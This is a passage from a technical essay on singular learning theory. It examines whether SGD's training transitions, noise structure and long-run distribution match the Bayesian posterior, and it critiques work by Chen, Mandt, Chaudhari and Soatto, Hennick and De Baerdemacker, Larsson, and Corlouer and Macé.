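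The sampler had the same difficulty. When Chen and colleagues ran it at n = 4,000, where the 6-gon should hold nearly all of the posterior, most chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left it, and only one of them reached the 6-gon. A larger n makes the barriers higher relative to the sampler's random motion. The failure therefore has little to do with SGD in particular, since any process that moves through parameter space in small steps, even one designed to sample the posterior, can get stuck in one phase.

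A barrier does not explain everything, because SGD also made a step against the posterior's ranking. At n = 1,000, the formula favors the 5-gon over the 5⁺-gon by about 30 to 1, and the samples put them in the same order. A run with 1,000 training examples that moves from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon therefore enters a phase with lower posterior probability. This does not contradict the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which requires only a crossing at some n, here 1,590. It does rule out the stronger reading that each training transition goes to a phase that is more probable at the training set's own size. SGD lowers the loss whenever it finds a way down, but in the posterior at n = 1,000, the small gain in accuracy does not yet outweigh the increase of 1.5 in λ.

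Murfet, one of the paper's authors, later gave Filan a more favourable summary, saying that SGD in the toy model "does seem to do the thing that the Bayesian posterior wants to do". He considered it very unclear whether this holds in general. His remark fits the rising λ and the order of the steps, but not the missing 6-gon or the step to the 5⁺-gon.

He also distinguished two cases in which one might use the theory to predict training. When two solutions lie far apart in parameter space, which one a run finds depends on its whole path, and he thinks it may be quite difficult to connect that with the posterior's preference. When two solutions are similar, but one is simpler and the other more accurate, the posterior's preference gives a definite prediction that researchers can test. The toy model supports his first point, since the 6-gon is a distant solution that the runs missed. His second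 point needs more caution, because the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon differ only in what the network does with its sixth feature, yet the prediction still depends on which n one puts into the formula.

The constant term may partly explain such mismatches. Murfet told Filan that it was not negligible at the sample sizes of the toy model. He speculated that differences in network initialisation, which strongly affect how SGD learns, might enter the Bayesian description through this term, because it contains the prior. If so, the predictions would be harder to check, since nobody can calculate the constant for a large network.

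Murfet does not expect a proof soon, and he does not think researchers have to wait for one. The local learning coefficient describes how the loss responds to perturbations of the weights, whether or not SGD matches the posterior. If it keeps changing at the same moments as independent signs of new structure in networks, he expects the question of a proof to seem "a little bit academic". This is a reasonable defence of λ as a measurement, but it does not cover predictions about which solution a run will reach, which need some version of the link between SGD and the posterior.

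The later paper *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the current one. The paper predicts that deep reinforcement learning will show plateaus in regret with sudden drops between them, and that λ will rise at each drop. This setting has an advantage over Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which the sample size stayed at 1,000. SGD collects new trajectories as it trains, and the paper counts all those seen so far as the data set, so the sample size grows during a run. But the toy model could hardly have contradicted the prediction that λ rises. A stronger test would be to find a system in which some ways of lowering the regret also lower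 λ, and to see whether training avoids them.

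## Theory of where SGD settles in the long run

None of the training runs in the toy model of superposition reached the 6-gon, although it had most of the posterior probability. Whether longer runs would have reached it depends on the distribution that SGD approaches in the long run and on how long it takes to get there. Langevin dynamics has a simple theory for both, but SGD has only approximations, each of which makes some assumptions that neural networks violate.

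### Temperature as an inverse sample size

With β written as 1/T and time rescaled, the equation for Langevin dynamics becomes

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dB,

where the temperature T sets the strength of the random jitter. Imagine a very large number of independent runs, and let ρ(w, t) be their density at time t. The gradient carries the runs downhill, and the jitter spreads them from crowded regions into emptier ones. The density therefore obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

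∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L + T∇ρ).

It stops changing when the two flows cancel at every point, which requires T∇log ρ = −∇L. The solution is ρ ∝ exp(−L/T).

If L is the average loss over the training examples, this matches the posterior with a flat prior when n = 1/T. In the toy model, the posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon near n = 601. Langevin dynamics with the same prior would therefore favour the 5-gon in the long run at T = 0.002 (n = 500) and the 6-gon at T = 0.001 (n = 1000).

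The correspondence is only about how heavily the loss is weighted. A run on 1,000 examples at T = 0.002 settles into a tempered posterior for all 1,000 examples, with the likelihood raised to the power 0.5. One can call 1/T the effective sample size to distinguish it from the size of the data set.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a small attention network learns to copy, adds weight decay of strength γ, which pulls the weights toward zero. The weights settle into a distribution with density proportional to exp(−γ|w|²/(2T) − L/T), which is a posterior whose normal prior has variance T/γ. Lowering T at a fixed γ therefore narrows the prior as well as sharpening the likelihood, whereas a Bayesian learner who receives more data keeps the same prior. Imitating that learner would require reducing the weight decay in proportion to T. The paper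 also defines L as a sum over the examples, so more data sharpens the distribution at a fixed T, which would not happen with the average loss that engineers usually minimise.

For SGD, the learning rate and the batch size set the temperature. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) approximates SGD by a continuous process with noise level η/(2b), where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. If the gradients of single examples had the same variance c in every direction, SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics at T = ηc/(2b).

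This formula does not include the number of training steps. At a constant learning rate and batch size, longer training brings a run closer to one fixed distribution, with one effective sample size, rather than taking it through the posteriors for larger and larger n. This holds even with a stream of fresh data, because new examples replace old ones in the gradient instead of accumulating. Lowering the learning rate is a closer analogue of increasing the sample size. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the effective sample size by 100, as does making the batches 100 times larger.

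Chen and colleagues kept both settings constant, so the steps in their loss curves are stages in the approach to a single equilibrium distribution. They cannot come from that distribution shifting from phase to phase as the effective sample size grows.

The correspondence may also explain why some of their runs moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, even though the 5⁺-gon had the lower posterior probability at the training set's size of 1,000. With η = 0.005 and b = 20, the effective sample size is 8,000/c. The 5⁺-gon becomes more probable than the 5-gon above about 1,590 samples, so it is the more probable of the two at SGD's effective sample size if c is below about 5. That is very likely in a network whose squared errors average less than 0.1. This explanation is approximate, since real minibatch noise is not equal in all directions. It also makes the absence of the 6-gon harder to explain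 by posterior probability, because the 6-gon's lead is far larger at 8,000 samples than at 1,000.

### SGD near a quadratic minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when SGD with a constant learning rate produces samples from a posterior. They make four assumptions:

1. The minibatch noise is Gaussian.
2. Its covariance matrix C is the same throughout the region that SGD visits.
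3. The steps are small enough for a continuous-time process to approximate them.
4. The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl, ½wᵀAw, which curves upward in every direction.

Under these assumptions, SGD settles into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, with a covariance matrix Σ that satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/b) C.

For a single parameter with curvature a and noise variance c, the variance of SGD's position is ηc/(2ba), where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The posterior for n examples has variance 1/(na). The two variances are equal only when η = 2b/(nc). For n = 1,000, b = 20 and c = 1, this learning rate is 0.04, eight times the rate Chen and colleagues used.

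With d parameters, one learning rate has to serve every direction, and an exact match is usually impossible. Mandt and colleagues choose the rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between SGD's distribution and the posterior, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions agree. The best rate is

η = 2bd / (n · tr C),

where tr C is the total noise variance over all directions. When the axes of the noise and of the curvature coincide, the equation for Σ gives a simple rule for the error that remains. SGD's variance along an axis equals the posterior's variance multiplied by the ratio of the noise on that axis to the average noise. An axis with twice the average noise is twice as spread out as it should be, and a noiseless axis has no spread at all. Replacing the learning rate by a matrix proportional to the inverse of C removes the error and produces exact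 posterior samples. For large networks the matrix is too big to use, since the cost grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on linear and logistic regression, where the measured covariance of the SGD steps closely matched the predicted one. They also analysed SGLD, the sampler researchers use to estimate λ, and found that it spreads too widely if its step size does not shrink to zero. In a quadratic bowl, extra spread raises the average loss of the samples and hence the estimate λ̂. Chen and colleagues' estimates for the three polygons with known λ were all too high, by 0.5 to 1.4. These overestimates are consistent with extra spread, but other errors could have caused them.

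The result describes how SGD's iterates are distributed around one minimum, but not how SGD divides its time between two minima. The summary sometimes given, "SGD is approximately Bayesian", therefore claims too much where phases are concerned. Training transitions happen during an early search period, which Mandt and colleagues distinguish from the final period, when SGD samples around its minimum. They find it hard to say anything general about the search period.

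Of these assumptions, neural networks most clearly violate the fourth. At a degenerate minimum some directions have no curvature, so a = 0 and the formula ηc/(2ba) gives an infinite variance. If the loss along such a direction grows like w⁴, Langevin dynamics still has an equilibrium, but its width is proportional to T^(1/4) instead of T^(1/2). At T = 0.0001, T^(1/4) is 0.1 and T^(1/2) is 0.01. If the loss does not grow at all, the run can drift along the set of equal loss. Singular learning theory was developed to handle degenerate minima, so an approximation that excludes them cannot establish the link between SGD and the theory.

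### Noise that differs by direction and position

The noise assumptions also fail. Chaudhari and Soatto measured the covariance matrix of the gradients in small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The matrix's rank was 0.3 to 2 per cent of its dimension, so nearly all directions received practically no noise. By the rule above, if 1 per cent of the directions share the noise equally, SGD's variance is a hundred times too large along those directions, even at the best learning rate, and zero along the rest. Mandt and colleagues noted this difficulty and assumed that the noise reaches every direction.

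Chaudhari and Soatto define a second function Φ(w) by writing the long-run distribution of SGD as exp(−Φ/T), with T = η/(2b). Under their assumptions, Φ equals the training loss if and only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every position. Otherwise SGD still performs a kind of Bayesian inference with a flat prior, but with Φ in place of the training loss, so its most probable locations need not be minima of the training loss.

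In singular learning theory, the loss term n L in the free energy comes to dominate the term λ log n as n grows. If Φ replaces the loss, the difference between Φ and L is multiplied by 1/T, just as the loss is. At a high effective sample size, even a small distortion of the loss can therefore outweigh any difference in λ.

Suppose a loss function of one parameter has two minima of equal loss and identical shape, separated by a ridge 10T high. The posterior gives each minimum half of the probability. If the noise variance is 1 to the left of the ridge and 2 to the right, the Fokker–Planck equation gives the left minimum about 210 times the probability of the right one, because a run leaves the noisier side more easily. The two minima have the same λ and the same training loss, so neither quantity predicts the imbalance.

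How much the noise of real networks varies with position is less clear. Chaudhari and Soatto compared the eigenvalues of the noise's covariance matrix at 20, 40 and 100 per cent of training, found them almost indistinguishable, and concluded that the noise can be treated as constant. But matrices with the same eigenvalues can have different eigenvectors, so the directions of the noise could still have changed. The comparison also covers only points that each network passed through in training, so it cannot show whether the noise differs between a phase the network visits and one it does not.

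Noise that differs by direction can also keep SGD from reaching equilibrium in the physicist's sense, where there is no circulation and the process is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. The distribution of runs can stay constant while individual runs keep circulating within it.

A run can circulate with only two parameters. Suppose the loss curves twice as steeply in the second parameter as in the first, and the noise tends to push both parameters the same way. If a kick from the noise moves the run from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the second parameter returns to zero faster, so the run passes near (0.5, 0.25) on its way back instead of retracing the diagonal. The return path from (−1, −1) also bends clockwise, so over many kicks the run circulates clockwise. If the noise is stronger in some directions than others but its axes line up with those of the curvature, the run spreads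 unevenly but does not circulate.

Chaudhari and Soatto prove, under their assumptions, that the most likely paths of SGD in the steady state are closed loops. To look for loops, they trained a small fully connected network on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels for 100,000 passes through the data and discarded the first 1,000. If the weights moved by Brownian motion around a minimum, their successive changes would contain all frequencies equally. The recorded changes instead had an excess of slow oscillations, and the weights remained correlated with their much earlier values. This is good evidence against simple Brownian motion but weaker evidence for loops, because slow drift along a flat direction could also cause long correlations.

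Chaudhari and Soatto assume that SGD has a unique steady distribution and conclude that this distribution is neither an equilibrium nor the posterior. Their result does not show that SGD fails to settle.

### The time it takes to cross a barrier

Even if SGD had exactly the posterior as its long-run distribution, a training run might still end far from it. Mandt and colleagues justify their attention to a single minimum with a result that goes back to Kramers in 1940. The time a random process takes to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. For Langevin dynamics at temperature T, the time is proportional to exp(h/T), where h is the difference in loss between the minimum and the lowest pass on the surrounding ridge.

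With T = 1/n, this is exp(nh). A barrier of 0.01 multiplies the escape time by about 150 at n = 500, by 22,000 at n = 1,000 and by more than 10¹⁷ at n = 4,000, the sample size at which most of Chen and colleagues' sampling chains stayed stuck at the 5⁺-gon.

The free energies of two phases don't determine how long a run takes to cross between them. In equilibrium, as many runs pass from phase A to phase B as from B to A, so the ratio of the phases' probabilities equals the ratio of the crossing rates. If a run in A is a thousand times more likely to cross in a given second than a run in B, then B ends up a thousand times more probable than A, whether a typical crossing takes a minute or a century. Training can therefore end before any run reaches the phase with the lowest free energy.

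When a barrier separates two phases, the posterior odds in favour of the lower-loss phase grow exponentially with the sample size n, but so does the time a training run takes to cross to it. The critical sample size therefore indicates when the move becomes favourable, but not when it becomes likely.

SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which also changes escape times, because these depend largely on the noise that pushes toward the pass over the barrier. If there is little noise in that direction, a run can take longer to cross a low barrier than a high one elsewhere. Of the 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started at 4-gons, 23 made no transition in 225,000 steps. Rare random escapes would produce this pattern, but so would slow movement across a plateau with no barrier, and we cannot tell from the loss curves alone which occurred.

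Many training transitions involve no barrier. A run can drift along a flat family of minima until it finds a way down, without ever climbing, and the time this takes depends on the distance and the strength of the drift. Kramers's formula therefore applies only to some of the steps in a loss curve. It explains why the converse claim, that every Bayesian transition shows up in training, has the least support in theory.

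### Vanishing noise and infinite time

Noise lets a run cross barriers, but it also spreads out the distribution the run converges to. Where SGD settles can therefore depend on whether one first takes the limit of vanishing noise or the limit of infinite time. Lavie and colleagues warn in an appendix that these two limits do not necessarily commute. Their theory works in a regime where the noise shrinks toward zero while the weight decay stays fixed, so Langevin dynamics becomes plain gradient descent with weight decay.

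In a simple example, a run starts in a shallow minimum with a loss of 0.1, separated from a deep minimum with a loss of 0 by a ridge with a loss of 0.3. At temperature T = 0.02, the equilibrium odds favour the deep minimum by about 150 to 1, and escaping the shallow one takes about 22,000 units of time. At T = 0.01, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and escape takes about 500 million units. If the run reaches equilibrium at each temperature before the noise is lowered further, all the probability ends up at the deep minimum as the noise goes to zero. If the noise is removed first, the run settles at the bottom of the shallow minimum and stays there.

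The order of the limits also determines whether complexity matters. When several minima tie for the lowest loss, the time-first limit concentrates on those with the lowest λ, as the free energy formula predicts. In the noise-first limit, λ does not select the minimum, and the end point depends on which basin contains the starting point. Gradient descent on the full data set has no minibatch noise, so its temperature is zero and its effective sample size is infinite, but we should not expect it to find the minima where the posterior concentrates as n goes to infinity.

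Lavie and colleagues' theory predicts the most probable state of the posterior, but gradient descent can stop in a local minimum. They therefore trained an ensemble of networks for each amount of data and reported the runs that reached the global minimum. They point out that SGLD would not need this selection if it ran long enough, because it would visit each basin in proportion to its posterior weight.

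Real training uses finite noise for a finite time, and which limit describes it better depends on the barriers. A run of t steps practically cannot cross a barrier of height h if exp(h/T) is much larger than t, that is, if h is well above T log t. For 225,000 steps, log t is about 12.3, so at an effective sample size of 8,000, T log t is about 0.0015. A barrier of 0.003 would then be too high to cross, even if every step counted as a separate attempt. The loss of the 5-gon exceeds that of the 6-gon by 0.0206, so a barrier much smaller than this difference could have kept the runs of Chen and colleagues away from the 6-gon.

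The argument also limits the analogy between a falling learning rate and a growing sample size. A run stays in equilibrium as it cools only if T falls no faster than about h/log t, and engineers usually lower the learning rate much faster. At some temperature the run stops crossing barriers and stays in its current phase. If such runs resemble a posterior at all, their distribution over phases reflects the temperature at which crossing stopped, while the spread within each phase reflects the final temperature, so no single n would describe both.

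### Diffusion on a porous landscape

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive a relation between SGD and the posterior that holds at degenerate minima. They start from the observation that, late in training, weights move more slowly than a Brownian particle would. A Brownian particle travels a distance proportional to t^(1/2) in time t. In sub-diffusion, the distance is proportional to t^(1/d_walk), where the walk dimension d_walk is greater than 2. A particle in porous rock moves this way because narrow channels and dead ends slow it down. Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat the low-loss region of parameter space as the pores.

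Two numbers determine the walk dimension in their theory. One is the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how the volume of the pores scales. The other is the spectral dimension d_s, which measures how fast the process spreads into that volume, so that the volume it has visited by time t grows like t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then gives

d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

To describe the distribution of runs, they replace the ordinary time derivative in the Fokker–Planck equation with a fractional one, which makes the process depend on its past. The fractional derivative, like the ordinary one, is zero in a steady state. Sub-diffusion by itself therefore affects how quickly SGD approaches its long-run distribution but not what that distribution is.

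The distribution depends on λ through the strength of the diffusion. A process needs a time proportional to ξ^(d_walk) to travel a distance ξ. Dividing the squared distance by this time gives an effective diffusion coefficient,

D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale over which one averages the fine structure of the loss. If D_ξ is constant in a region, the steady state there is proportional to exp(−γLₘ/D_ξ), where γ is the learning rate and Lₘ the average loss on m examples. With γ = 1, raising this density to the power mD_ξ gives exp(−mLₘ), the likelihood. SGD's steady state is therefore a tempered posterior with a flat prior, and its temperature is D_ξ. This is the correspondence n = 1/T again, except that the temperature now depends on λ and so can differ from one region to another.

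Replacing SGD's uneven noise with a single number D_ξ is a weak point. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the noise matrix is proportional to the curvature matrix of the loss, and show that a small enough learning rate or large enough batches bring it arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This happens because the whole matrix shrinks toward zero. The ratio between the noise in steep directions and the noise in flat ones does not change, and the shape of the steady state depends on that ratio. In a quadratic bowl with noise proportional to curvature, the equation of Mandt and colleagues gives SGD the same spread in every direction, while the posterior is narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones.

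Measurements on trained networks support sub-diffusion itself. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained three small language models on children's stories for another 1,000 steps and found that the distance travelled grew with time t as t^0.33, t^0.32 and t^0.49. A power law explained 98 per cent of the variation in each case. For image classifiers they had fine-tuned, the exponents were 0.004 or less, so the distance grows by at most 2 per cent when the time grows a hundredfold.

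However, these fits do not test the formula for d_walk, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimate d_s by multiplying the fitted slope of the distance curve by 2λ, which makes the formula hold automatically. Their check that d_s ≤ λ therefore only tests whether the slope is at most 1/2. Showing that λ controls how fast the weights spread would require an independent measurement of d_s.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the link with the posterior on the "two moons" problem, which involves separating two interleaved crescents of points. They trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on the same 512 points from different random starts, for 200 passes through the data. They discarded the runs that had not converged and sorted the remaining solutions into clusters. They sampled the posterior with SGLD, drawing 1,000 samples per chain. SGD's solutions tended to have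 low λ and were more concentrated in one cluster than the posterior samples were. After SGD's distribution was corrected with the tempering formula at ξ = 0.5, its cluster shares nearly matched the posterior's. The KL divergence between them was 0.009, about as large as that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57 per cent of the time.

The close agreement is less persuasive than it appears, because they chose ξ by comparing the theory's predictions with the same SGD solutions used in the test. They also started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. Chains that start there and take small steps are unlikely to find a region that SGD missed, so the test was unlikely to detect a probable phase that SGD could not reach. Finally, the formula for the steady state applies within a region where D_ξ is constant. It does not determine how probability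 is divided among separate regions, which is what the cluster shares measure.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker read the formula for D_ξ as implying that diffusion is faster where λ is small, which is true only when ξ is above 1. With d_s = 10 and ξ = 2, D_ξ is 0.5 at λ = 15 and 0.25 at λ = 20. With ξ = 0.5, D_ξ is 2 and 4 at the same two points, so diffusion is faster where λ is large. Whether SGD's temperature rises or falls with λ therefore depends on ξ, a fitted constant whose value the theory does not give.

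A separate result in the paper relates λ to how long a run stays in a phase, independently of ξ. When noise is equal in all directions, the time to leave a flat region is proportional to the region's volume and inversely proportional to the noise strength and the size of its exits. Since the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε scales like ε^λ, a run stays longer in a phase with lower λ. At ε = 0.01, lowering λ by 1.5 makes the stay a thousand times longer if the exits and other constants are the same. The volume that gives a simple phase its weight in the posterior therefore also slows a run's departure, so training could plausibly linger in simple phases even if it never reaches equilibrium.

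Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory assumes that SGD reaches an approximate steady state. They leave open how long that takes and what happens if label noise keeps probability circulating. They also acknowledge that the theory does not fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step size separately for each parameter and which engineers use for most large networks. The derivation requires λ to be constant in the region it describes, and they write that this tends to be true away from phase transitions. Because λ changes during a transition, the theory describes SGD's behaviour within a phase but does not explain how SGD moves between phases.

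## How noise moves SGD among equally good parameters

The lowest-loss parameters of a neural network usually form connected sets instead of isolated points, so a run that has reached such a set can keep moving without changing its loss. For large n, the posterior concentrates around the points of the set with the lowest λ, but it is not obvious that SGD should drift toward the same points. In *My impression of singular learning theory*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant could see why SGD would favour broad basins, but wrote "I don't see a mechanism" for it to favour the points where several broad basins cross, which is the preference specific to singular learning theory.

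Another participant offered a small example, the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x with loss θ₁²θ₂². This is the loss with two crossing axes from the first section, and the posterior prefers the crossing because m is higher there. All points on the axes give the same function, but which of them a run ends near matters if it stops slightly off the axes. If both parameters are off by 0.01, the slope of the function is 0.0001 near the origin and about 0.01 near the point (0, 1).

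### Langevin dynamics on a set of minima

Larsson explains how Langevin dynamics moves among equally good parameters. He takes a loss V that is zero at the minima and positive elsewhere, and lets β become very large. A run that starts at a minimum then stays close to the set of minima as it moves.

His two-parameter example is

V = x₁^(2k₁) · x₂^(2k₂),

which is zero on both axes. Suppose a run starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. The noise pushes x₂ away from zero, and the gradient quickly pulls it back. Meanwhile x₁ changes slowly, so one can treat it as fixed and ask how x₂ is distributed. Its density is proportional to exp(−βV), and for this density the average of βV is 1/(2k₂), whatever the value of x₁. The drift of x₁ is

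−β ∂V/∂x₁ = −(2k₁/x₁) · βV.

Putting in the average value of βV gives

dx₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂)/x₁ dt + √2 dB.

The gradient is zero on the axis, but the noise keeps the run slightly off it, where the gradient has a component toward the origin. The same drift follows from the width of the valley. At position x₁, the noise spreads x₂ over a width proportional to x₁^(−k₁/k₂), and the drift is the derivative of the logarithm of this width. The run therefore moves toward the wider part of the valley, and the drift grows without limit as the run approaches the origin.

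If k₁ = k₂, as in the loss θ₁²θ₂², the run reaches the origin and stays there. By a standard formula, the probability that a run starting at distance x has reached the origin by time t is exp(−x²/(4t)), which is 78 per cent for x = 1 and t = 1. If k₁ is larger than k₂, the run reaches the x₂-axis, where λ is 1/(2k₁), lower than the 1/(2k₂) on the x₁-axis. It then moves along the x₂-axis indefinitely and can pass through the origin, where λ and m are the same as on the rest of that axis.

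For a general analytic loss, Larsson divides the zero set into strata of points with the same λ and m. He derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each stratum and shows that a run can leave a stratum only at its edge, where the neighbouring points belong to a more singular stratum. The run would then move only to lower λ or, at equal λ, to higher m, and would end in the most singular stratum it can reach without leaving the zero set. A more singular minimum on the other side of a barrier would not affect the run.

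Earlier work that Larsson cites found that SGD drifts toward flat minima, but it assumed that the minima form a smooth surface and that the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. Under that assumption, λ at every point on the surface is half the number of independent perpendicular directions, so drifting toward flatter minima could not lower λ.

Larsson's result only partly answers the objection, because two steps of the argument remain unproved. He shows that the diffusion's Dirichlet form, an integral that characterises it, converges on each stratum as β grows. This does not imply weak convergence of the random paths to the candidate motion. He also does not rigorously construct a single process that joins the motions on the separate strata.

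The result also requires an analytic loss, which networks with ReLU units do not have, and noise of equal strength in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary training. Larsson considers uneven noise particularly interesting when its covariance matrix equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, but his method does not cover this case because the resulting process is no longer symmetric in time.

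The motion is also slow compared with the descent to the set of minima, which takes on the order of 1/η steps at learning rate η. In Larsson's scaling, one unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps, or 10,000 steps at η = 0.01.

### Minibatch noise on one-parameter landscapes

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer and Macé, 2024) simulates SGD on landscapes with one or two parameters. The models have the form f(x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial. The inputs are standard normal and the target outputs are pure noise with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore Q(w)², and the best models have Q(w) = 0.

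In these models the noise has a simple structure. The gradient on a batch is

2∇Q(w) · [ Q(w) · (average of x²) − (average of xy) ],

where the averages run over the batch. Every step therefore points along ∇Q or against it, and the batch affects only its length and sign. At a minimum, Q is zero but the second average is not, because of the noise in the outputs, so the run still receives random kicks along ∇Q. The covariance of these kicks is proportional to the Hessian, which is the case that Larsson singles out. In directions where the Hessian is zero, SGD receives no kicks.

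The first simulation used the loss (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ with w₀ = 1.8, which has a quadratic minimum on the left (λ = 1/2) and a degenerate one on the right (λ = 1/4). Corlouer and Macé started 10,000 runs at random points between the two and ran SGD for 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20. The share of runs at the quadratic minimum fell exponentially, and almost all runs ended at the degenerate one, where the posterior also concentrates.

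This agreement probably has little to do with λ. At a minimum with curvature a, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, so the run moves away from the minimum if ηa is above 2. The sharp minimum has curvature 32w₀⁴, or about 336, so it becomes unstable at a learning rate of about 0.006. Corlouer and Macé found that runs escaped when the learning rate was above about 0.007. The same calculation predicts escape at a learning rate of 0.01 when w₀ is above 1.58, and they observed it above 1.6. Instability also explains why the batch size had little effect and why the sharpness of the minimum mattered more than the height of the barrier. A wide quadratic minimum has the same λ as a narrow one, but SGD does not escape it through this instability.

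Work by Maximilian Engel in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* gives general conditions that determine which global minima are stable under gradient descent and SGD when there are many of them. The conditions limit where SGD can end up, but they concern the behaviour of individual steps rather than the volume of low-loss parameters.

In the second simulation, the loss was (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, which has degenerate minima at w₀, with coefficient λ = 1/6, and at −w₀, with λ = 1/4. Runs that started in the basin of −w₀ never left it, even with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. More runs ended at w₀, but only because its basin is wider. The barrier between the minima peaks at −w₀/5, so 60 per cent of starting points drawn uniformly between them lie on the side of w₀. That share depends on the starting distribution and does not change with n.

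The posterior odds of w₀ over −w₀, by contrast, grow with n, but only like n^(1/4 − 1/6) = n^(1/12), so a millionfold increase in the sample size roughly triples them. Corlouer and Macé are right that the posterior eventually concentrates at w₀ and the SGD runs do not, but at any realistic n a large share of the posterior would remain at −w₀.

### Two landscapes with a valley and a special point

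A barrier can always explain why a run in one dimension fails to reach the more singular minimum. In two dimensions, the minima can form a valley that leads to the most singular point without any barrier. Corlouer and Macé studied two such landscapes,

(w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² and (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴.

Both are zero on the line w₁ = 0. In both, the origin is the most singular point of the line.

The post's values of λ are twice the standard ones. Its formula assumes a product of powers of the parameters, so it does not apply directly at the origin. In polar coordinates, with w₁ = r cos φ, the losses become r⁶ cos²φ and r⁸ cos⁴φ, and the volume element is r dr dφ. The ratios from the first section are then (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3 for r and 1/2 for the angle in the first landscape, and (1 + 1)/8 = 1/4 for r and 1/4 for the angle in the second. In the first landscape, λ is therefore 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 on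 the rest of the line. In the second, λ is 1/4 everywhere on the line, and the origin differs only in having m = 2.

The table compares the posterior, Langevin dynamics and minibatch SGD on these landscapes for learning rate η, batch size b and loss Q². Neither Larsson nor Corlouer and Macé make this comparison, but their formulas allow it. The last row assumes a flat prior on the disc of radius 1.

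| | (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| λ and m on the line | 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1 |
| λ and m at the origin | 1/3, 1 | 1/4, 2 |
| Langevin drift along the line | −2/w₂ | −1/w₂ |
| Average drift of SGD along the line, per step | −4η²w₂³/b | 0 |
| n at which half the posterior is within 0.1 of the origin | 1.5 million | 9 trillion |

The posterior density is the same at every point of the line because the loss is zero there, but the valley is wider nearer the origin. Its width is proportional to 1/w₂² in the first landscape and to 1/w₂ in the second. Integrating the second width from a small distance out to 1 gives a logarithm, so the weight near the origin grows only like log n, and it takes about nine trillion samples for the disc of radius 0.1 around the origin to contain half the posterior. With 5,000 samples, the number Corlouer and Macé plot, this disc contains about 10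 per cent of the posterior in the first landscape and 4 per cent in the second, though it covers only 1 per cent of the area.

Close to the line and away from the origin, the losses are approximately w₂⁴w₁² and w₂⁴w₁⁴, which have the form of Larsson's example. The ratio of the exponent along the line to the exponent across it is 2 in the first landscape and 1 in the second, so under Langevin dynamics the drifts along the line are −2/w₂ and −1/w₂. Both are strong enough that, in the limit of large β, a run reaches the origin and stays there. At finite β it can leave again, and in the long run the fraction of time it spends near the origin equals the posterior probability of that region at n = β.

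**SGD on the first landscape.** On the line, ∇Q points straight across the valley and has length w₂². Each batch therefore moves the run off the line, and the gradient then pushes it back and slightly toward the origin, a motion Corlouer and Macé call a zigzag. These two effects balance when the average of w₁² is η/b. The gradient's component along the line is about 4w₁²w₂³, so w₂ shrinks by 4η²w₂³/b per step on average.

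This drift points toward the origin, as in Langevin dynamics, but it weakens near the origin, whereas the Langevin drift strengthens. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, SGD would need about 75,000 steps to go from a distance of 1 to 0.5 and about 2.5 million to reach 0.1. The simulations agree with this qualitatively. After 5,000 steps the runs had moved inward but had not reached the origin, and they slowed considerably as they approached it. Corlouer and Macé conjecture that both SGD and the posterior end up entirely at the origin in the limit of infinite time.

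On the second landscape, ∇Q is zero everywhere on the line, so the gradient of every batch is too, and a run on the line never moves. A run that starts beside the line moves toward it and hardly along it. For example, from w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 1, it follows the direction of ∇Q and reaches the line at about w₂ = 0.96. The noise pushes the run forwards or backwards along the same curve, which changes its arrival time but hardly changes where it arrives. In the simulations, the runs stayed spread out over the whole line, and their distances from the origin remained constant. Corlouer and Macé call degenerate directions "sticky" for this reason.

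The second landscape is the clearest counterexample to the idea that SGD drifts toward the points where the posterior concentrates. No barrier separates the SGD runs from the origin, and Langevin noise would take them there. They stay where they are because minibatch noise disappears in the same directions as the curvature. However, this landscape tests only the effect of higher m at equal λ, and at ordinary sample sizes the posterior favors higher m very little. The first landscape tests a difference in λ, and there SGD moves in the predicted direction.

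The example θ₁²θ₂² from the online discussion behaves like the first landscape. A step of SGD replaces θ₁ by θ₁ − ηgθ₂ and θ₂ by θ₂ − ηgθ₁, where g is a number that depends on the batch. Working out the squares shows that

θ₁² − θ₂² becomes (θ₁² − θ₂²)(1 − η²g²).

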